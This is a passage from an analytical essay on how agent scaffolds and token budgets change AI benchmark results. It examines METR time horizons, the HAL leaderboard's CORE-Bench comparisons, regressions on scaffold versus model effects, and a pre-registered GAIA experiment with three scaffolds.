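The second row is the most troubling for measuring enhancements. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes, with the other results unchanged. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its horizon is three hours shorter. An enhancement that only removed careless errors on short tasks would have a multiplier of 0.75.

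This happens because the slope of the fitted curve changes. METR's curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless errors there make the fit shallower. For a model near the end of the task range, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the errors shortens the 50% time horizon. The length of task that the model completes 80% of the time almost doubles, to more than two hours. The same enhancement would therefore have a multiplier of 0.75 at 50% reliability and nearly 2 at 80%.

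METR's January note describes the reverse case, in which better results on very hard tasks lower the 80% horizon. This can happen because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. Holding the slope fixed is the sensible remedy when comparing scaffolds, because extra successes can then only raise the fitted horizon. METR also found that one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each.

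The last row of the table shows how much a few tasks can affect the time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon falls by 40%. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one problem that Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of problem. But a scaffold that happened to suit these tasks would appear to improve the model's software work in general.

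Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR estimated that this exaggerates the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

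In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This error would cancel out in a multiplier, but random errors in the times of individual tasks don't cancel as completely. If a task that METR lists at ten hours really takes three, a scaffold that solves it gets too much credit. ErnestScribbler estimates that including uncertainty about the human times widens the intervals for single models by 14%, so this uncertainty is a smaller problem than the shortage of long tasks.

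Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The February comparison presumably included the penalty, but because it applied to both scaffolds, it is unlikely to have changed the conclusion.

### Equal multipliers, unequal gains

Even a precisely measured multiplier would mean different things at different points on the scale. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data from 228 tasks and 26 models.

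Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty and let the average difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so on average a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. They conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

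The invented enhancement described earlier raised success from 40% to 50%, which gave a multiplier of 1.6. If success falls only a quarter as fast with task length in the flat region, the same improvement there gives a multiplier of 6.5, enough to move a horizon from 3 minutes to almost 20. Someone who saw only the multipliers would think the enhancement had helped the weaker model far more.

The evidence for the flat region is fairly strong. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so this problem probably has little effect on the comparison of Claude Code and Codex. It would matter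 more for enhancements to GPT-4-era models.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on human time, much like a capability index. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's straight line seems to average out the flat region. A multiplier calculated from METR's fit may therefore be a decent measure of how much an agent's ability has grown, even where it is a poor measure of how much longer the agent's tasks have become.

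That agreement may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again or rise sharply. METR's November update extends into that range, so a multiplier measured there may not be comparable with one from the older suite.

In its January note, METR also cautions that doubling a horizon does not double how much work an AI can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some jobs also need a success rate of 98% or more. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Until someone builds such a benchmark, time horizons will show little of the benefit of an enhancement that makes an agent highly reliable.

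### Multipliers in other kinds of work

A model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon in other fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where models struggle to perceive what is on the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Multipliers may differ between fields just as much. A scaffold that described the screen accurately could lengthen horizons in visual computer use many times over but do nothing for programming, where the model already works with text. A better file editor would help with programming but not with visual computer use.

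Time horizons may not work at all in some fields. OpenAI found that the prices of the freelance software jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success. Nguyen and Fithian cite two other cases where human time predicted success poorly, one involving video and the other a wide range of office and labour-market tasks. When human time is a weak predictor, the slope is close to zero, and a small gain in success multiplies the horizon many times over. At a slope of 0.1, raising success from 40% to 50% would multiply the horizon by about 17.

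METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Claude Code and Codex give an agent better ways to edit files, run code and keep track of a plan, but it isn't obvious that these would improve its judgement.

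### A larger effect from a larger budget

Some enhancements produce a large multiplier. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks, measured by the time human experts need. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours, a multiplier of about 3.4.

Some of this may come from the second attempt itself rather than the extra tokens, because only the failed tasks were retried. If attempts were independent, a second attempt with the same budget would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 at a slope of 0.6. Real attempts are far from independent, as the 83% agreement in METR's data shows, so the effect of the second attempt was probably much smaller. Rerunning every task with the larger budget would have been a fairer test.

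Other work suggests that the token budget itself strongly affects success on hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software benchmarks by about 25%.

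Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled its token budget, perhaps because the 8 million tokens it already had were close to enough. Persistence may also help more on hacking tasks than on METR's tasks, since an agent can keep trying different attacks until one works. And a larger budget doesn't help an agent that submits a poor solution early, as Opus 4.5 did in the run with the four-step plan.

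The value of a larger token budget also depends on the model. According to The Decoder, AISI measured several models at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and the newer ones gained more from the increase. The best models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. On those trends, the multiplier from the larger budget doubles roughly every four months, so a multiplier measured on last year's model would badly underestimate the effect of the same increase on a current one.

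A comparison between scaffolds therefore needs a stated budget, and preferably more than one. AISI found that agents need more computation for tasks that take people longer, both on its own hacking tasks and on METR's software tasks. A tight limit thus lowers scores most on the long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon, and it would penalise a scaffold that uses many tokens for planning. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) draws agents' scores as flattening out sooner than people's as spending rises. If that is right, two scaffolds that score very differently on a small budget could score similarly on a large one.

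AISI keeps its standard cap at 2.5 million tokens, even though it knows this understates what models can do, because without the cap they solve too many of its tasks for it to calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more.

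## Changing the scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, measured in points and dollars

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, tests AI agents on nine benchmarks and records the cost of each run. It often runs the same model under two or more scaffolds, so its results show how changing the scaffold affects both accuracy and cost. In the most striking case, switching from HAL's own scaffold to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 42.2% to 77.8% on a test of reproducing scientific results and nearly halved the cost. The same switch lowered the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1.

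### How HAL tests agents

HAL's benchmarks cover programming (SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO), scientific research (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode), web browsing and online research (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA) and airline customer service (TAU-bench Airline). The team ran 21,730 task attempts for about $40,000 for the paper that introduced HAL, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. HAL's website now reports 26,597 attempts, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies agent reliability.

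Most benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) have at least one scaffold made for their kind of task. SWE-Agent, for example, gives the model commands for editing a code repository. The HAL team also built a generalist scaffold with web search, a Python interpreter, a file editor and other common tools. HAL logs every model call and multiplies the token counts by a list of prices to calculate the cost.

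The dollar figures are calculated rather than taken from actual bills, and most of them ignore the discount for cached text, which the provider has already processed in an earlier call. Agents resend much of their history with every call, so real bills could be a lot lower. Most results also come from a single run, because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much.

On CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, the specialised scaffold was more accurate than the generalist one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it also cost more in 20 of the 24. Which scaffold costs less per solved problem depends on the model. In the paper's results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, Opus 4.1 solved 27 of 50 problems with SWE-Agent at $66 per solved problem, and 21 with the generalist at $23. GPT-5 solved 23 with SWE-Agent at $7.08, but only 6 with the generalist at $9.60. SWE-Agent's real costs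 were lower because it uses caching that HAL doesn't count. Its accuracy is also uncertain, since the website now lists 68% for Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent, up from 54% in the paper.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, each drawn from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent receives the paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. HAL's usual scaffold is CORE-Agent, whose prompts give specific directions for reproducing papers. In late 2025 an outside contributor, Nicholas Carlini, submitted runs that used Claude Code instead.

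The accuracies and total costs below come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages. The other columns are calculated from them. Each arrow runs from CORE-Agent to Claude Code.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Cost of 45 tasks | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% → 77.8% | 35.6 | 1.57 | $168.99 → $87.16 | $8.89 → $2.49 |
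| Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% → 62.2% | 24.4 | 1.00 | $97.15 → $68.33 | $5.71 → $2.44 |
| Sonnet 4 | 28.9% → 46.7% | 17.8 | 0.77 | $50.27 → $65.58 | $3.87 → $3.12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% → 42.2% | −8.9 | −0.36 | $412.42 → $331.79 | $17.93 → $17.46 |

The four models rank in the same order whether their gains are measured in points, log-odds or cost per completed task, and Opus 4.5 gains the most. Claude Code made Opus 4.1 worse by the first two measures and slightly better by the third. Opus 4.1 reproduced four fewer papers with it, but its total bill fell by a slightly larger percentage than its successes did, so each success cost 3% less. Sonnet 4's total bill rose by 30%, but its successes rose by 62%, so each one also cost less.

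Changing the scaffold also makes comparisons in model generations unreliable, because it changes how many points a generation is worth. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 lowers the score by 8.9 points with CORE-Agent but raises it by 35.6 with Claude Code. Claude Code's benefit to Opus 4.5 is also 35.6 points, which equals exactly one generation if the generation is measured with Claude Code and minus four if it is measured with CORE-Agent.

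Each result is one run on 45 tasks, so the margins of error are large. If the runs are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 17 to 54 points for Opus 4.5's gain and 4 to 44 for Sonnet 4.5's. The intervals for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 both include zero. Opus 4.1's 8.9-point drop with Claude Code may therefore be chance, and turning up the reasoning setting in CORE-Agent lowered its score by the same amount. The contrast between the two Opus models is harder to attribute to chance, because their changes in score differ by 44 points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 72.

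The measured gain from switching scaffolds also depends on the baseline. HAL ran these models in CORE-Agent at two reasoning settings, and lists no setting for the Claude Code runs. The HAL team's own account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), uses the better CORE-Agent run for each model. On that basis, Sonnet 4.5 gained 17.8 points instead of 24.4, and Sonnet 4 gained 13.3 instead of 17.8. Sonnet 4's better run cost twice as much as its other one, though, so the drop in its cost per completed task grows from 19% to 53%. Against the generalist scaffold, which scored 33.3% according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page, Claude Code would add 44.4 points to Opus 4.5's score.

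### Regrading by hand

Some of Opus 4.5's failures in Claude Code were the grader's fault. The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. In some cases the three results were identical, which left no room for tiny rounding differences, and the grader rejected correct answers. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The HAL team checked the answers by hand, accepted them on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page gives the new score as 95.5%, or 42 of 44, and declares the benchmark solved. (Eight extra successes would bring the original 35 to 43, so either one of the eight or the removed task must already have counted as a success.)

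These errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Stronger agents found correct methods that the designers hadn't expected, and the grader marked those methods wrong.

HAL shows a regraded score only for this run, so 95.5% can't be compared directly with CORE-Agent's 42.2%. If CORE-Agent deserved no extra credit, it would score about 43% on the remaining tasks, and the gain from Claude Code would be 52 points, or 3.3 in log-odds. If it deserved credit for all eight regraded tasks, it would score about 61%, and the gain would be 34 points, or 2.6 in log-odds. The gain before regrading was 1.57 in log-odds. In the second case, correcting the grader would leave the gain in points almost unchanged but add about one unit in log-odds, because 42 of 44 is so close to the top of the scale.

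### Why Claude Code did so well

METR found no clear gain from Claude Code for the same model, but it compared Claude Code with ReAct and used different tasks. The HAL team suggests two possible reasons for its own result. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

If CORE-Agent's instructions were the problem, part of the 35.6 points came from removing them, and ReAct might have done nearly as well as Claude Code. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on these 45 tasks would be a good test. The generalist scaffold's low score is some evidence against this explanation, since it doesn't have those instructions. However, the team built both scaffolds with the same software library, smolagents, so they may share other weaknesses.

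The HAL team had planned to compare models by running them all in the same scaffold, because it assumed a scaffold would affect them about equally. After this result, the team said it was considering choosing scaffolds to suit each model. That would make for a fairer comparison but make it harder to tell how much of a score came from the scaffold.

### Up to a hundred times cheaper

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data to estimate how much scaffolds matter in general. For each benchmark, they plotted a separate frontier of accuracy and price for each scaffold. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving is worth roughly two years of progress.

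Two years is the top of the range, not a typical result, and a comparison between frontiers can change the model as well as the scaffold. In HAL's results for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12.8% of the tasks for $0.19 with Self-Debug, a scaffold that has the model correct its own code. The cheapest generalist run that scored at least as well used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $48.28, about 250 times as much. Much of that difference comes from model prices, since Claude's tokens cost at least 30 times as much as Gemini's.

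The paper reports results for seven model configurations with both scaffolds on this benchmark. In all seven, the generalist cost 3 to 27 times as much as Self-Debug and was less accurate. The saving at equal accuracy would be larger, so a factor of 100 is plausible for some models, but these pairs don't measure it directly.

The conversion into years also needs care, because falling prices keep producing savings each year, while a buyer can switch away from a poor scaffold only once. The saving from switching also depends on how poor the old scaffold was. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results are relative to one particular generalist scaffold, and that a baseline without tools would have made the others look far better.

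### Scaffolds that help some models and hurt others

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish "rising-tide" changes, which help nearly every model, from "turbulent" ones, which help some and hurt others. They found roughly equal numbers of each. Self-Debug is a rising-tide change. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a research scaffold called Open Deep Research was turbulent. The switch raised Claude Opus 4 from 30.3% to 57.6% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning from 64.2% to 35.8%. Across all the models, pairs kept the same order in only about 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

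Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, has two specialised scaffolds. SeeAct works mainly from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% for $271 | 36.3% for $237 |

Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use gave Sonnet 4 ten more successes for an extra $1,331, or $133 each. It made GPT-5 worse and more expensive, and GPT-4.1 better and cheaper. The HAL paper concludes that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, which fits every model it tested with both scaffolds except GPT-4.1. The average effect across the three models would be a poor guide for anyone using one of them.

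### How much variation scaffolds explain

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds account for more of the differences in HAL's results. They began with a regression that predicts a run's score from the benchmark and the cost:

logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + β × log(cost) + error

This regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so benchmark and cost explained about half of the variation, after a penalty for the number of variables. They then refitted it with an effect for each model, and again with an effect for each scaffold instead. The scaffold effects improved the fit more, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. The result was similar when they added both sets of effects one after the other, in either order.

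The comparison is uneven because HAL uses most of its scaffolds on only one benchmark. The regression can fit the effect of each of those scaffolds to a single benchmark, but it has to give each model one effect across all the benchmarks where it appears. A model that is good at programming and bad at browsing gets an average that fits neither. Controlling for cost may also hide some differences between models, since a better, more expensive model gets credit only for doing better than its cost predicts.

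HAL also has little data for comparing scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues count only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and on USACO they list 13 models but 14 combinations of model and scaffold. That means at most one model ran in both scaffolds and can be used to compare them directly.

Log-odds give heavy weight to scores near zero, and the generalist scaffold produced several such scores. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, o4-mini at high reasoning solved 50% of the problems with SWE-Agent and 2% with the generalist scaffold, a gap of 3.9 in log-odds. The gap for Opus 4.1 between the same scaffolds was only 0.5. Scores as low as 2% may come from a technical mismatch between model and scaffold, in which case they are weak evidence about good scaffold design.

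Shares of variation also depend heavily on which systems are in the sample. In the Claude Code comparison, the scaffold accounts for 36% of the variation in the four models' eight accuracy scores, the model for 31%, and the interaction (how much the scaffold's effect differs between models) for 33%. Without Opus 4.1, the scaffold's share rises to 64% and the interaction's falls to 5%. A result such as "scaffolds matter more than models" therefore describes a particular set of scaffolds and models, and a sample with several very weak models could easily reverse it.

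### The opposite result from Exgentic

Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, found the reverse. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes it as a test of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than agent design did, although the design still mattered for a given model.

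The two studies compared different kinds of scaffold. Exgentic connected general-purpose agents to every benchmark without customising how they solved the tasks, while HAL mostly compares a specialised scaffold with a generalist one. Competent general-purpose agents may differ little from one another on average, even if a specialised scaffold beats all of them on its own benchmark. Averaging over six benchmarks would also hide a design that helps on some and hurts on others, whereas the results of HAL's single-benchmark scaffolds are not averaged in this way. Gundlach and colleagues also adjusted for cost, so they were explaining price-performance, whereas Rodionov describes Exgentic's result in terms of performance.

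Rodionov's own experiments suggest that specialised scaffolds still have an advantage. He used an agent based on Codex to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Even with the recent model GPT-5.6-sol, the general version did worse than a version organised around these games. Having a short script, instead of the model, decide when to reset a game closed about 34% to 60% of the gap. The general agent already had the instructions for resetting, so the script made it follow them more reliably.

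The two results are compatible. For a buyer choosing among good general-purpose agents, the model probably deserves more attention than the scaffold. But changing the scaffold may be worth more than changing the model if a specialised scaffold exists for the job or the current one suits the model badly.

### Rankings that change with the scaffold

The regression by Gundlach and colleagues has no term for the interaction between model and scaffold, so it can't capture the erratic changes they found elsewhere in the data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured these interactions on 22 benchmarks, including all nine of HAL's. It compared model rankings under two scaffolds, using the same models and tasks. The estimates of agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

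Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. HAL can therefore be useful for ranking these agents on these tasks even where it is unreliable for ranking models.

More tasks would do little for the second question. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance from models responding differently to scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 however many tasks there are, while ten scaffolds would allow 0.91. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 with the scaffolds available. The same limit applies to measuring a scaffold's average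 value with only a few models.

### Dollars and tokens

Opus 4.1 was on HAL's Pareto frontier more often when the frontier used tokens instead of dollars, because its tokens were the most expensive in the paper, at $15 per million for input and $75 per million for output. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the dollar frontier for seven of nine benchmarks, more than any other model.

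A price cut can change the dollar frontier without any change in the agents. On AssistantBench, o3 scored 38.8% for $15.15 and GPT-5 scored 35.2% for $41.69, so GPT-5 was not on the frontier. But OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release. At the original price, the same o3 run, with the same token counts, would have cost about $76, and GPT-5 would have been on the frontier between o3 and the cheaper o4-mini.

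Prices also explain why Opus 4.5 looks more efficient than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent. It cost half as much per completed task, $8.89 against $17.93, but its tokens sell for a third of the price. At equal token prices, Opus 4.5 would have cost about 50% more per completed task than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but less than half as much in Claude Code.

Token counts avoid this distortion, but they are a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because a large model needs more computation per token.

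Even in dollars, the lowest cost per success doesn't identify the best agent. Three systems are on HAL's current frontier for CORE-Bench Hard:

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, generalist scaffold | 4 of 45 | $2.05 | $0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 9 of 45 | $12.55 | $1.39 |
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 35 of 45 | $87.16 | $2.49 |

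The agent with the lowest cost per completed task fails on 41 of the 45 papers. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code costs $2.44 per completed task, slightly less than Opus 4.5, but it isn't on the frontier. For the same total cost, a buyer could send about three quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1 in CORE-Agent, and expect to complete 63% instead of Sonnet's 62%. With 45 tasks and one run of each system, that one-point difference is far too small to guide a decision.

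## Three scaffolds on GAIA, measured by accuracy and cost per correct answer

In June 2026 Starace published an experiment that ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions from the GAIA benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 14 or 28 percentage points, depending on how one treats runs that a software fault cut short. The most accurate scaffold for Opus also raised its cost per correct answer, while the most accurate scaffold for Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the cheapest.

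### The questions and the scaffolds

GAIA questions have short answers that a program can check, and finding them often takes web research. One of the easier questions asks which word the last amendment deleted from a certain federal rule, as shown on Cornell Law School's website. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model tried each question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 planned runs. Of these, 5,907 finished without a technical error, and the other 348 were all runs of Claude models.

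The study was pre-registered, meaning that Starace had put the predictions on public record in advance. It compared these scaffolds:

- ReAct, the simplest of the three, is the standard agent for this benchmark.
- Planner-actor-rater splits the work into three roles. A planner writes a short list of steps, an actor carries them out and submits an answer, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. It is a simpler relative of METR's Triframe.
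- Planner-then-executor has a planner write one detailed plan, including the required answer format, and an executor follow it. Nobody revises the plan or checks the answer.

The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column leaves out the runs that the software fault interrupted. In the other column, those runs count as wrong answers.

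| Model | Level | Gap, all runs | Gap without interrupted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 23.3 (15.7 to 35.8) | 25.0 (16.8 to 36.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 6.9 (1.3 to 18.2) | 13.4 (5.6 to 24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 12.6 (3.8 to 22.6) | 2.9 (1.0 to 10.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.7 (1.3 to 15.7) | same |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 3.8 (1.3 to 11.9) | same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 20.2 (12.0 to 28.7) | 26.2 (17.4 to 35.8) |
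| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 9.7 (2.3 to 19.8) | 22.1 (12.6 to 33.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 14.0 (6.6 to 22.1) | 27.9 (21.3 to 35.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 16.7 (9.7 to 24.0) | same |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 5.8 (1.9 to 13.2) | same |

All of these intervals exclude zero, but that proves little, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative. The margins of error on GPT-5.5's pairwise comparisons suggest that its Level 1 gap would be about 4 points even if the three scaffolds were equally good. No pair of scaffolds differs significantly for GPT-5.5 at either level or for Gemini at Level 1, but the larger gaps are much too big to be due to chance.

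### How interrupted runs changed the gap

The fault involved a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. In long runs, the testing software removed old material, including some web addresses, to make room. When Claude then tried to fetch a page whose address had been removed, Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software library didn't recognise, and the run ended. Starace patched the library for the third round of attempts, but runs kept stopping. The fault ended 314 runs in total.

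ReAct browsed the web with a different tool and lost no runs this way, so counting the interrupted runs as wrong lowers only the two planning scaffolds' scores. At Level 2, where the planning scaffolds were ahead for Opus, this halved their measured lead. At Level 1, it created a gap between scaffolds that otherwise scored nearly the same. With all runs included, ReAct is the best scaffold for Opus (83.0%) and planner-then-executor the worst (70.4%). Without the interrupted runs, planner-then-executor is the best at 83.6%.

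Starace treats the results without interrupted runs as the corrected ones, and they are probably closer to the truth. But leaving those runs out amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished. That is probably too generous, since the fault tended to interrupt long runs that needed a lot of web research. In the planning scaffolds, it ended 8% of Claude's runs on Level 1 questions and 16% on the harder Level 2 questions.

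The fault stopped 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2. Planner-actor-rater's lead over ReAct is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 31 points if all would have succeeded. If they would have succeeded at ReAct's rate of 56%, the lead is 23 points, which seems a more reasonable guess than either published figure. Only five of the 314 interrupted runs were first attempts, and none of those involved Opus. Comparing only first attempts would avoid the problem almost entirely, but it would discard two thirds of the data.

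### Ranking by accuracy and by dollars

Starace's "cost per correct" is the cost per completed task, counting each question as a task. The next table shows accuracy and cost per correct answer, excluding the interrupted runs.

| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9%, $0.40 | 48.3%, $0.29 | 23.4%, $0.31 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0%, $0.44 | 78.9%, $0.67 | 79.5%, $0.27 |
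| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0%, $0.24 | 80.7%, $0.50 | 83.6%, $0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6%, $0.25 | 83.0%, $0.25 | 84.3%, $0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1%, $0.34 | 84.3%, $0.20 | 84.9%, $0.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4%, $0.83 | 50.7%, $0.55 | 24.5%, $0.47 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3%, $0.82 | 74.4%, $0.97 | 71.0%, $0.83 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8%, $0.57 | 83.7%, $0.75 | 82.4%, $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4%, $0.49 | 75.2%, $0.41 | 86.0%, $0.23 |
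| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4%, $0.51 | 77.9%, $0.51 | 82.2%, $0.29 |

In six of the ten rows, the most accurate scaffold also has the lowest cost per correct answer. One of the exceptions, Opus at Level 1, depends on a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy. The other three are the Claude models at Level 2, where the accuracy and cost rankings differ with or without the interrupted runs. For Haiku, the cheapest scaffold is the least accurate. For Sonnet and Opus, the more accurate the scaffold, the more each correct answer costs.

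Ranking the scaffolds by cost per correct answer reverses their order by accuracy, but most buyers would choose planner-then-executor, which is second in both rankings. Moving Opus from ReAct to planner-then-executor adds 27 points at Level 2 and raises the cost per correct answer by only 5%. Each extra correct answer costs about 65 cents, hardly more than the average. Switching from there to planner-actor-rater adds another 1.3 points, well within the margin of error, at about $11 per extra correct answer.

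Which model gained most from replacing ReAct also depends on the measure. The table compares ReAct with each model's most accurate scaffold at Level 2.

| Model | Best scaffold | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Change in cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Planner-actor-rater | 27.9 | 1.40 | +33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Planner-actor-rater | 22.1 | 0.97 | +18% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Planner-actor-rater | 19.3 | 0.81 | −33% |
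| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Planner-then-executor | 16.7 | 1.00 | −53% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planner-then-executor | 5.8 | 0.36 | −43% |

Opus ranks first by gain in accuracy points but last by change in cost per correct answer. GPT-5.5 gained very little accuracy, but its cost per correct answer fell by 43%, which a report in points alone would leave out. Gemini ranks fourth in points and second in log-odds, because it started from a higher score than Sonnet or Haiku.

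The dollar differences for Claude come mostly from caching. On Level 2, Opus used about 314,000 tokens per question in both ReAct and planner-actor-rater, but ReAct cost $0.32 per question and planner-actor-rater cost $0.60, counting all runs. Anthropic charges little for rereading cached text, but more than the normal input price for storing new text in the cache. ReAct keeps adding to one conversation, so it mostly rereads cached text. Planner-actor-rater stored 59,000 tokens per question, compared with ReAct's 17,000, probably because each role has its own prompt.

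Across all the models, Gemini with planner-then-executor has the lowest cost per correct answer at both levels. It also has the highest accuracy at Level 2, so it is the only system on the Pareto frontier there. At Level 1, GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold got one more answer right than Gemini in 159 attempts, so the frontier consists of those two systems. Starace lists three systems on the frontier at each level, but some of them don't belong there.

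Measuring cost per question instead of per correct answer changes the frontier. Haiku with planner-then-executor then joins it at both levels, at about 60% of Gemini's price, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

### Scaffold gains in model tiers

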